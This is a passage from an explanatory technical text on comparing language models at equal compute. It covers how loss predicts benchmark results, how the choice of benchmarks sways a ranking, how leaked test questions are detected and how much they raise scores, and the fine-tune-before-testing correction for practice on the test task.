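Changing the architecture shifts the average by at most 0.16, while replacing FineWeb-Edu with either of the other corpora raises it by 0.64 to 0.87. Architectures can differ more on individual tasks. The Mamba and Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu both reached a loss of 2.90 on that corpus, but on ARC-Easy their losses were 5.27 and 5.73, respectively.

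### What the law leaves open about architecture

The law relates training loss to test loss. It does not describe how much compute a model needs to reach a given training loss, which can still depend on architecture. Suppose two architectures train on the same corpus, and one needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a given training loss while the other needs 2 × 10²¹. If both lie on the same curve, they will do equally well on other text once they reach that loss. The study would then show no effect of architecture, although one design is twice as efficient. At equal compute, the more efficient design would be further along the curve and would score better.

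Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained only very small models. The largest used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/12,000 of Olmo 3 7B's compute. The public models extend the range, but nearly all of them were trained on The Pile, so they provide less evidence about the effect of changing the data at larger sizes.

One group of public models, the 1.7-billion-parameter Llama models that the creators of FineWeb trained to compare corpora, lay noticeably off the curves for the same data and architecture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that weight tying could be the reason. A model with tied weights uses the same table of numbers to read tokens and to predict them, and their own models did not tie weights. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a small design choice can move the curve.

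Other experiments have found clearer effects of architecture. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How does Architecture Influence the Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?*, compared models with equal loss on the same training corpus. Making a GPT model's feed-forward layers eight times wider lowered its average score on nine tasks from 45.8 to 44.6. These layers process each token separately. They also compared a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters to a dense one with 1.3 billion. The mixture-of-experts model had a lower loss on text like its training data, 2.32 against 2.38, but a slightly higher loss on Wikipedia. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it scored 72.7 and the dense model scored 78.1. *LLMs on the Line* did not test mixture-of-experts models.

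Changes to the training method can have similar effects. *Nexus* (2026) reports better benchmark results from a modified optimiser at nearly the same pretraining loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) finds that models differing only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, sometimes perform differently on later tasks even when their losses are similar. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a new design for very deep networks beat the standard one on benchmarks despite a slightly higher training loss.

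*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, compares several strategies for expanding the training data and finds that all its models fall on one curve relating validation loss to benchmark results. This may be because the expanded datasets stayed close enough to the original text. On balance, equal loss on a shared corpus is a good but imperfect sign that two models will perform similarly elsewhere. For models with different corpora, such as Olmo 3 and Falcon Mamba, equal loss on some validation text would not justify expecting this.

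### How the choice of benchmarks can reverse a ranking

Benchmark scores measure what people want from a model more directly, but someone has to choose the benchmarks. For example, two hypothetical models might have the same architecture and compute, but model A trained on more mathematics and code, while model B trained on more general web text and books.

| Group of tasks | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
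|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52 | 40 | 12 |
| Code | 38 | 28 | 10 |
| Exam questions | 62 | 63 | −1 |
| Everyday reasoning | 70 | 76 | −6 |
| Factual recall | 48 | 58 | −10 |
| Average | 54 | 53 | 1 |

With one benchmark from each group, A wins by 54 to 53. If the evaluator uses two benchmarks from each of the last three groups and the scores within a group are alike, B wins by 57.8 to 56.3. The ranking depends on the share w of the suite that tests mathematics and code. A leads by 11 points on average in those two groups and trails by 5.7 in the other three, so its overall lead is

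11w − 5.7(1 − w),

which is positive only if w is above about 34%. Nothing about the models themselves makes 34% the right dividing line. Anyone who publishes an overall average can calculate this break-even share, and readers can then compare it with their own needs.

The separate gaps between A and B in the five domains are more useful than the average, which hides them. They also suggest a cause, since a model that does better in mathematics and code but worse in factual recall probably had a different data mixture. For GSM8K and HumanEval, where small models get almost nothing right, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports bits per byte on the correct answers instead of accuracy.

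**Held-out suites.** Models tend to do better on the benchmarks their developers used to choose training data than on similar ones. To check for this, Ettinger and colleagues kept four benchmarks out of Olmo 3's development: MMLU Pro, DeepMind Math, LBPP and BBH. If a model's lead shrinks sharply on such a suite, part of the lead was specific to the benchmarks its developers had watched. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier model in the series, urges all developers to declare which tasks they used in development and which they held out. It also notes that other developers may have used the tasks its own team held out, which would favor those developers' models in the comparison. Each of Olmo 3's four held-out benchmarks matches an ability its developers were already targeting, so good results on them do not show that the model is equally strong in areas they did not target.

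If scores in each group varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, independently of the other groups, chance could explain a gap of up to about 2.8 points in one group and 1.2 in the average. A's overall lead of 1 point could therefore be due to chance, but its lead in mathematics and its deficit in factual recall are far too large for that. Some benchmarks are too noisy to include. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) leaves BoolQ out of its main results because scores moved by ten points between seeds. Released models usually come from a single run, so the evaluator has to estimate the noise from repeated runs of similar models.

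## Checking for leaked test questions

A model can also score well because its training corpus contained the benchmark's questions or answers. Matching two models on compute does not rule out this contamination. The test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems, is about 1.4 million tokens. A hundred copies would make up about 0.002% of Olmo 3 7B's training tokens and would not visibly change its C = 6ND compute estimate.

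### How test questions get into a corpus

Most benchmarks are public, so a web crawl can pick up their questions and answers. Deleting exact copies may leave other text that reveals the answers. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions, distilled samples and synthetic data. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a corpus of machine-translated text, adds translated questions to the list. Synthetic text can spread a leak even if the developer never handles the benchmark, because a model that has memorised a test question may write a version of it as an exercise for the model being trained.

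Two developers with the same compute can easily end up with different amounts of leaked test material in their training data. A corpus collected before a benchmark came out may already contain some of its questions if the benchmark's creators took them from older public sources, such as mathematics competitions. A later crawl may also contain many copies of the benchmark itself. Developers also differ in how thoroughly they remove duplicates and test questions, and even careful ones miss some. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3's instruction-following model. Olmo 3's developers have since corrected the error.

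### How much leaked questions raise scores

Some researchers plant test questions in a training corpus and measure how much scores rise. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) pooled questions from seven benchmarks, held out 10,000 of them and scattered the rest through the training text in varying numbers of copies. Each model in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

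| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies of the test questions in the training data add 6 points to the smallest model's score and almost 16 to the scores of the two largest. Longer training shrinks the gain. When the smallest model trained on 15 times as many tokens, even 12 copies had no measurable effect. Bordt and colleagues also inserted questions four times into the training data of a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain, leaving about 2 points. The effect of heavy leaks may last longer. In a 1-billion-parameter run, *Train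 Once, Answer All* (2025) still found a significant effect from 144 copies after a long stretch of clean text.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026). They used MATH, where a model has to write out a solution instead of choosing an option. They trained a separate model for each combination of size (34 million to 344 million parameters) and number of copies of the test set in the training data (0 to 3,162). With up to 10 copies, scores stayed near those of models trained without the test set. At about 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

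The gain came entirely from memorization. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, every model they retested scored almost zero, as the clean models did. Since models this small can't solve MATH problems at all, the experiment can't show how leakage combines with real ability. The amount of leaked text was also extreme. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of all training tokens. Reaching the same share of Olmo 3 7B's training text would take nearly 90,000 copies.

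The timing of a leak matters as well as its size. For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of models, at 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, in which the two models differed only in whether text had been planted in their training data. Some test questions raised accuracy after appearing only once in 100 billion tokens, but the effect was weaker with 500 billion tokens. In the smaller models, text planted only in the first quarter of training left no trace at the end, while text planted only in the last quarter had a stronger effect than text spread throughout. Leaks in mid-training, which comes after most of pretraining, are therefore the most worrying. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of French and English models, reports that deliberately adding test questions at that stage brought an 8-billion-parameter model up to the benchmark scores of leading models.

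### Choosing a check

The right check depends on what the developer has released, and each can miss some kinds of leak.

| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search the corpus for matching text | The corpus | Paraphrases and translations |
| Compare the published order of questions with shuffled orders | The probabilities the model gives to text | Questions that appeared singly or in another order |
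| Let the model complete or continue the test | The model's unrestricted output | Questions that it learned from but can't recite |
| Change the wording or numbers of test questions | Checked alterations and answers | Leaks that also help with the altered version |
| Write a fresh twin of the benchmark | Many new questions of equal difficulty | Effects smaller than the sampling error |

### Searching an open corpus

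A common method is to flag every test question that shares 13 consecutive words with the training corpus. The evaluator can then rescore the models without the flagged questions or, with enough compute, remove the matching text and retrain the models. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports doing both for the DCLM corpus. On nine of twelve tasks, fewer than 0.3% of the questions matched. The researchers deleted the matching 0.13% of the corpus's 630 million rows and retrained models with 1.34 billion parameters. They concluded that leakage did not explain the benefit of their method for selecting text.

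This kind of search misses paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training examples that teach the solution to a test question in different words. They searched all of Olmo 3's later training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, using numerical representations of meaning to find candidates and a language model to judge them. They found at least one such example for every MBPP problem and for 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. They then tested filters published by several developers. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the examples, and all of them together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

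Not all of these examples should be called leaks. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain one. Spiesberger and colleagues count such a function as a duplicate because learning it is enough to solve the problem, but knowing how to flatten a list is also ordinary programming knowledge.

It is also unclear how much paraphrases raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, including 500 rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. After ten passes, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models fine-tuned on clean data. In the Hubble experiments, by contrast, pretraining on paraphrased MMLU questions did not help models answer the originals. Fine-tuning repeats a small dataset many times at the end of training, so it probably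 has a larger effect than a few paraphrases in trillions of tokens.

### Testing what a model can recite

When the training corpus is closed, researchers may still be able to detect a leak by testing the model. One method is an order test. The order of questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model that never trained on the file should not systematically give that order a higher probability than other orders. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) compares the probability the model gives to the whole benchmark in its published order with the probabilities it gives to random orders. If the model never trained on the file, the published order has a one in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than all of 999 random shuffles.

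*MEGAVERSE* (2023) uses this threshold and reports signs of contamination on several multilingual benchmarks in 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. A positive result is strong evidence that a model trained on the file, but it doesn't show how many points the model gained.

Another approach is to give the model the beginning of a question and see whether it can supply the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word when given the first 60% of the question. MATH-500 is a subset of MATH, and AIME is an American mathematics competition.

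| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros on the two newest benchmarks make it unlikely that the Qwen models are just good at guessing how mathematics problems end. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Prompt length matters because some endings are easy to guess. Given 80% of the text, even Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 problems.

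Memorization may not explain all of Qwen's lead in mathematics. Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems, and the results on those problems suggest that Qwen2.5 really is stronger than Llama 3.1.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a test that leaves little room for guessing. Its researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. They counted a leak only when a model wrote out another complete test question that was not in the prompt, including any options and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

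| Base model | HumanEval leaked (%) | GSM8K leaked (%) | Original average | Average with leaks marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 80.1 | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 4.4 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 5.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.8 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first to last. The evidence of a leak is very strong, but the new ranking is less certain because a model might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2 to 17.2. It earned those 17.2 points on the 19.9% of questions it did not recite, so it answered about 86% of them correctly. If 86% were its real ability, the leak would have added about 5 points rather than 74. Its real ability could be lower, though, because it may have memorised questions that it did not recite.

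A fairer correction gives partial credit. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose

corrected score = average of [p × c + (1 − p) × y].

The correction for leaked questions uses three values for each question: y, which is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not; p, the estimated probability that the question leaked; and c, the estimated chance that the model would have answered correctly without a leak. To estimate p reliably, the developer has to plant some known test questions during training, so an outsider usually can't apply the correction to a finished model.

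### Altered and fresh questions

Changing the numbers in a question takes little effort, but larger changes can make the question harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested two AI agents on 89 programming tasks and modified versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Both may have relied on familiarity with the originals, or the modified tasks may be harder. Kimi's lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5, a change well within the noise for 89 tasks.

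A fresh twin is a new benchmark that imitates an old one as closely as possible. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, made one for GSM8K, called GSM1k. Human annotators wrote its 1,205 problems without help from any language model, and the team matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K's. When shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, people picked out the new problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones, so the twin did not seem harder.

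Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Most versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models scored lower, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave the GSM8K text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, which suggests that leakage was part of the cause. But one model with a large drop gave the text a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models showed hardly any drop even though their training data contained a few GSM8K questions. Training on similar problems can also cause a drop, and can matter more than leaked questions.

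### When an 8-point lead shrinks to 3

Suppose models A and B used equal compute, and an evaluator tests both on a public benchmark the size of GSM8K and a similar benchmark the size of GSM1k. All scores here are invented.

| | Public test, 1,319 questions | Fresh twin, 1,205 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A correct | 60% | 54% |
| Model B correct | 52% | 51% |
| A's lead | 8 points | 3 points |
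| Only A correct | 20% | 17% |
| Only B correct | 12% | 14% |

Because both models answer the same questions, the sampling error depends on how often just one of them is right. If a is the share that only A answers correctly, b the share that only B does, and n the number of questions, then

standard error of the lead = √[(a + b − (a − b)²) / n].

This gives a standard error of 1.5 points for the lead on the public test and 1.6 for the lead on the twin. The 95% intervals, about two standard errors either way, are 5.0 to 11.0 points on the public test and −0.1 to 6.1 on the twin. The lead is 5 points smaller on the twin, and this difference has a standard error of √(1.5² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.2 points and a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9.

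The public test probably overstates A's lead, but by an uncertain amount. The remaining 3-point lead could be real or due to chance. The twin would need about 2,700 questions to detect a true 3-point lead four times out of five. These intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

A harder twin would lower both scores, so the change in A's lead is a safer measure than A's drop alone. If the twin is 1 point harder for both models, the difficulty explains all of B's 1-point drop but only 1 point of A's 6-point drop, leaving 5 points unexplained. This reasoning fails if the extra difficulty affects A more than B, for example because the new problems involve longer calculations that A handles badly.

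Even if the 5 points are real, they may not come from leaked questions. A's developer may have trained on many similar problems or chosen the version of the model that did best on the public test. A completion test on both models would help separate these explanations. The remaining 3 points can't be attributed to A's architecture either, because the two corpora still differ in other ways.

### When a check finds nothing

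A corpus can contain leaked test questions even when a check finds none. In their work on correcting scores, Wei and colleagues tested several detectors that look for unusually high probabilities on test questions. The detectors separated leaked from clean questions almost perfectly when the leaked ones had been planted 64 times or more, but they ranked a question planted once above a clean one only 52 to 56% of the time, barely better than chance. A single copy still raised accuracy on some benchmarks in the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens.

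A newly written test that matches the old one can also miss a leak in a strong model. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral took special care to clean the data of its largest model alone. They think it more likely that the model could solve new problems whether or not it had trained on the old ones. A leak may then exist but add little to the score. Anyone who reports finding no leak should state which check they used, how many questions it covered and how large an effect it could have missed.

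## Giving every model the same practice on the test task

A model can gain an advantage on a benchmark without training on any of its questions. A developer who expects people to judge the model by multiple-choice exams and school mathematics can put more of both into the corpus. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and don't regard it as cheating. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP Neo included instruction data in pretraining. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering, and Google and Meta used benchmark scores to help choose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3. A quality filter may also favour task-like text, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that deliberately selects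 documents for their similarity to benchmark examples.

Nobody can remove practice on the test task from a finished model, and developers rarely disclose how much it had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore propose giving every model more practice. They fine-tune each model on the same large set of task examples before testing it, so that earlier practice no longer gives some models an advantage. This partly restores the approach used in BERT's time, when researchers trained every model on a benchmark's own training examples before testing it.

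### Newer and older models at equal compute

The study covers 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, all with a known number of training tokens. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided them at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention practices of this kind. They then fitted

A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε.

- A is the model's accuracy and C its training compute, estimated as 6ND.
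- r is the score from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU.
- c_e is the logarithm of the compute at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and α is how fast they rise after that.
- N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute.
- ε is noise.

Suppose, with an invented slope, that MMLU accuracy rises by 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute above 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. An older model with the compute of Olmo 3 7B, 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, is about 1.28 powers of ten above that threshold and should score 25 + 15 × 1.28 ≈ 44. If θ is 7.3 points, a newer model with the same compute should score about 52. The older model would need three times as much compute to match it, and a reader could easily mistake that difference for a compute multiplier of three from better architecture.

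The estimates of θ were 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, both statistically significant. The formula fitted the scores well, with an R² of 0.94 on MMLU and 0.90 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all 56 models on the same practice data. For multiple-choice questions, they used MMLU's auxiliary training set, which has about 100,000 examples (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For mathematics, they combined two public collections of worked problems, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, which together have about 600,000 examples (200 million tokens). Each model went through the data three times. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the mathematics practice takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of Olmo 3 7B's training compute, so a developer could have included as much practice in pretraining without visibly changing the total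 compute.

After this fine-tuning, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. Many older models rose from chance to well above it. The newer models gained much less than the older ones, as one would expect if they had already received similar practice.

The result doesn't depend much on the dividing date or the learning rate. It held when the date moved two months in either direction. When newer models used whichever of five learning rates gave them the best MMLU score and older models kept their original rates, the gap moved from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer. The same pattern appeared in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, where the newer ones led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K before the shared practice.

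When the models were divided by language instead of date, those trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K at equal compute. This lead also disappeared after the shared practice, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it that bilingual text improves reasoning.

### Recreating the gap

Equal scores after fine-tuning do not prove that practice caused the original gap, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to produce a similar gap on purpose. Using only the older models, they copied each of the larger ones and trained the copies for one pass on the practice data. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the real lead of newer models. After both groups received further practice, the difference shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

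They also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only compute and benchmark score. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K, where guessing would give 50%. Once the older models had trained on 64,000 practice examples, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 52% on both.

Changing the test format provides separate evidence. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use the cloze format, which does not show the model the answer options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both as multiple-choice tests in the style of MMLU, and rewrote MMLU as a cloze test. The table gives the gap in points between newer and older models, regardless of which group scored higher. Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant.

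| Benchmark | Cloze format | Multiple-choice format | Multiple-choice format after shared practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Each row uses the same questions, so the newer models' lead can't come simply from knowing more of the answers. Leaked questions are also an unlikely cause, since they would probably have helped in cloze format too. The newer models were mainly better at reading a list of options and naming a letter, an ability that an ordinary MMLU score mixes with knowledge.

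The correction worked less well on some harder tests. Newer models also led on five benchmarks from Hugging Face's second leaderboard, whose creators had looked for tests without leaked questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reused their fine-tuned models without adapting the practice data to these tests. The lead fell from 1.4 points to 0.2 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 1.5 to zero on MuSR. On BBH, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 2.5 to 1.5 and was no longer significant. But significant leads remained on MMLU Pro (2.4 points, down from 3.6) and on the hardest problems in MATH (1.3, down from 1.6).

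The practice data may have been a poor match for MMLU Pro and MATH. MMLU Pro questions have ten answer options, while most of the practice questions had four, and MATH uses far more LaTeX than the practice problems did. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU Pro to four options, the lead after practice fell to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. That supports the explanation, but part of the remaining lead could still be a real improvement.

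### Model families and progress per unit of compute

The correction can change comparisons between developers as well as between older and newer models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared three families of models that had probably received very different amounts of practice. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on The Pile, which is unlikely to contain much text resembling the tests. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on web text, which may contain more. Alibaba deliberately included instruction data in Qwen 1.5's pretraining.

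Before the shared practice, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better on both MMLU and GSM8K, while every Pythia model scored no better than guessing. From the Pythia scores, a developer could have concluded that making the models larger was pointless. After the shared practice, all three families followed nearly the same curve relating compute to score. Across all 56 models, MMLU rankings shifted by an average of 4.8 places, and by as many as 16.

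Giving every model the same practice also reduced the apparent progress of newer models over older ones. This progress can be measured by plotting the best score reached with each amount of compute or less, once for the older models and once for all models, and taking the area between the two lines. The shared practice reduced this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K.

This measure leaves out progress in making models more efficient to run. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with similar training compute, but it takes much less compute to run.

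### Sudden jumps with scale

On some benchmarks, small models score no better than guessing, but larger ones improve sharply beyond a certain amount of compute. Researchers call this emergence. It complicates equal-compute comparisons because two similar models may be on opposite sides of the jump.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that where the jump occurs depends on practice. They tested the older models at several points during fine-tuning and refitted the threshold c_e each time. They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute. The table gives the results for MMLU.

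| Practice examples so far | Compute at which scores start to rise | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.95 |

Without practice, the threshold was around the compute of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 examples, it fell to around that of Pythia 410M, and a straight line explained nearly all the variation in scores. On GSM8K, which required more practice, the threshold fell from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP after 320,000 examples, and the R² rose from 0.52 to 0.86.

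Suppose two models are each trained with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, one with plenty of multiple-choice practice and one with none. The model without practice is still below its threshold, so it scores about 25% on MMLU. The model with practice has almost ten times the compute of its own threshold. With an invented slope of 14 points per tenfold increase in compute, it would score about 38%. The 13-point gap would not measure any difference in knowledge between the models.

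Some researchers had attributed emergence to the use of accuracy as the metric, which gives no credit for coming close to the right answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore rescored MMLU with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities for the options are from the correct answer, but the sharp improvement remained. Cloze format gave a smoother curve even with accuracy, so they prefer it for predicting larger models' results from those of smaller ones.

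### Applying the correction to two models

The following procedure combines the original study's method with the lessons of later work:

1. Score both models in cloze and multiple-choice format. If one leads only in multiple-choice format, unequal practice is the likely reason. This check requires no training.
2. Find practice data for the same kind of task, such as the training set of a similar benchmark. Match the number of options and the notation, and remove any of the test questions.
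3. Fine-tune both models on the same examples for the same number of passes. Try several learning rates for each model, and choose between them on separate validation questions.
4. Test both models at intervals and continue until neither is improving.
5. Repeat with another practice set if there is one, and report the gap before and after.

Using a single learning rate for every model could hide a real advantage of the newer models. In the original study, the usual rate lowered the scores of Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B, the Qwen 2 models and two OLMo models, all in the newer group, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a lower rate for them.

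Here is an invented example with two models tested on GSM8K.

| Practice examples | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 31 | 21 |
| 64,000 | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| 300,000 | 63 | 59 | 4 |
| 600,000 | 64 | 61 | 3 |
| 900,000 | 64 | 61 | 3 |

Stopping after 64,000 examples would have left a misleading lead of 8 points. By the end, practice had reduced the lead from 21 points to 3. With 1,319 questions, this remaining lead has a standard error of about 1.5 points if exactly one of the models is right on 29% of the questions, so the true lead could be anywhere from 0 to 6 points.

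Olmo 3 and Falcon Mamba would be good candidates for this test because, judging by their late data mixtures, Olmo 3 probably had much more practice in mathematics. Fine-tuning both on the same problems would show how much of their 21-point gap in mathematics remains after similar practice.

The correction takes far more computing time than an ordinary test. Fine-tuning all the models took Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 400 hours for the evaluations. It also requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning service, which some commercial developers do not readily offer.

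### The causal assumptions

To attribute the newer models' lead to practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues need assumptions about how date, compute, practice and score affect one another. They assume that a model's date influences its compute and the amount of practice in its training, that compute may also influence practice, and that all three can affect the score. In simplified form,

practice = g(C) + φN + noise,

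score = f(C) + ψN + γ × practice + noise.

At equal compute, a newer model's expected lead is ψ + γφ, where γφ comes from practice on the test task and ψ from everything else, such as better architecture. Nobody can observe how much practice each model has had, but fine-tuning can bring every model to the same level. The remaining lead is then ψ, and the reduction is γφ.

| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
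| Lead from practice, γφ (standard error) | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
| Lead from everything else, ψ (standard error) | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

The estimates of ψ are close to zero, but the one for GSM8K is imprecise. Two standard errors either way give a range of about −6 to 6 points, so the newer models could have had a real advantage of several points in mathematics. The estimates are also averages over many models, so one new architecture could be much better than the average even if newer models as a group were not.

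The calculation also assumes that practice after pretraining has roughly the same effect as practice during it. The classifier's failure to distinguish fine-tuned older models from newer ones supports this. A second assumption is that the benefit of practice levels off and that fine-tuning continues until it does. Otherwise, a model that had more practice before fine-tuning would still be ahead afterward, and the correction would count its remaining advantage as part of ψ. The older models did catch up, which suggests that the practice was sufficient for MMLU and GSM8K.

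### Whether fine-tuning hides real differences

One objection is that fine-tuning may teach the skill itself. If one model learned mathematics in pretraining and the other learned it only from 600,000 worked problems just before the test, equal final scores do not mean that the two were equally good before fine-tuning.

The objection is weaker for MMLU than for GSM8K. MMLU's auxiliary training set consists largely of reading comprehension, so it can't have taught the models much of the law, medicine or history that the test covers. The cloze results also showed no significant difference in knowledge. GSM8K's practice problems closely resemble the test, and there is no similar check. Still, the practice did not bring every model to the same level, since scores after fine-tuning rose steadily with training compute, with an R² of 0.96 on GSM8K.

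Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, examined whether the corrected rankings reflect something already in the models. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings across benchmarks using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they agree no more than chance. The average tau rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order, up from 76%.

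They also measured how well each model predicted newly published text from 2025, which none of the models could have trained on. Base models' rankings on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed well with their benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78. Such close agreement would be unlikely if fine-tuning had created the final rankings. For instruction-tuned models, the average tau was only 0.51, probably because instruction training makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

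This evidence is weaker for equal-compute comparisons than it appears, because the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and differences in size may account for much of the agreement. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, for example because it failed to improve more than a fifth of the models. The method may work less well on benchmarks like those.

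Whether the correction removes too much also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Zhang and colleagues recommend the correction for people who plan to adapt a model, and ordinary testing for people who want to know how a model performs as it is. An engineer choosing an architecture should not prefer one because its model has had more practice on the test task, since practice is easy to add.

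Developers' incentives are another reason for the correction. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a benchmark as a game between developers who can train their models for it. In this game, current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could do better by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, fine-tuning every model before the test gives a single equilibrium, in which models are ranked by their underlying quality.

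### Missing practice data

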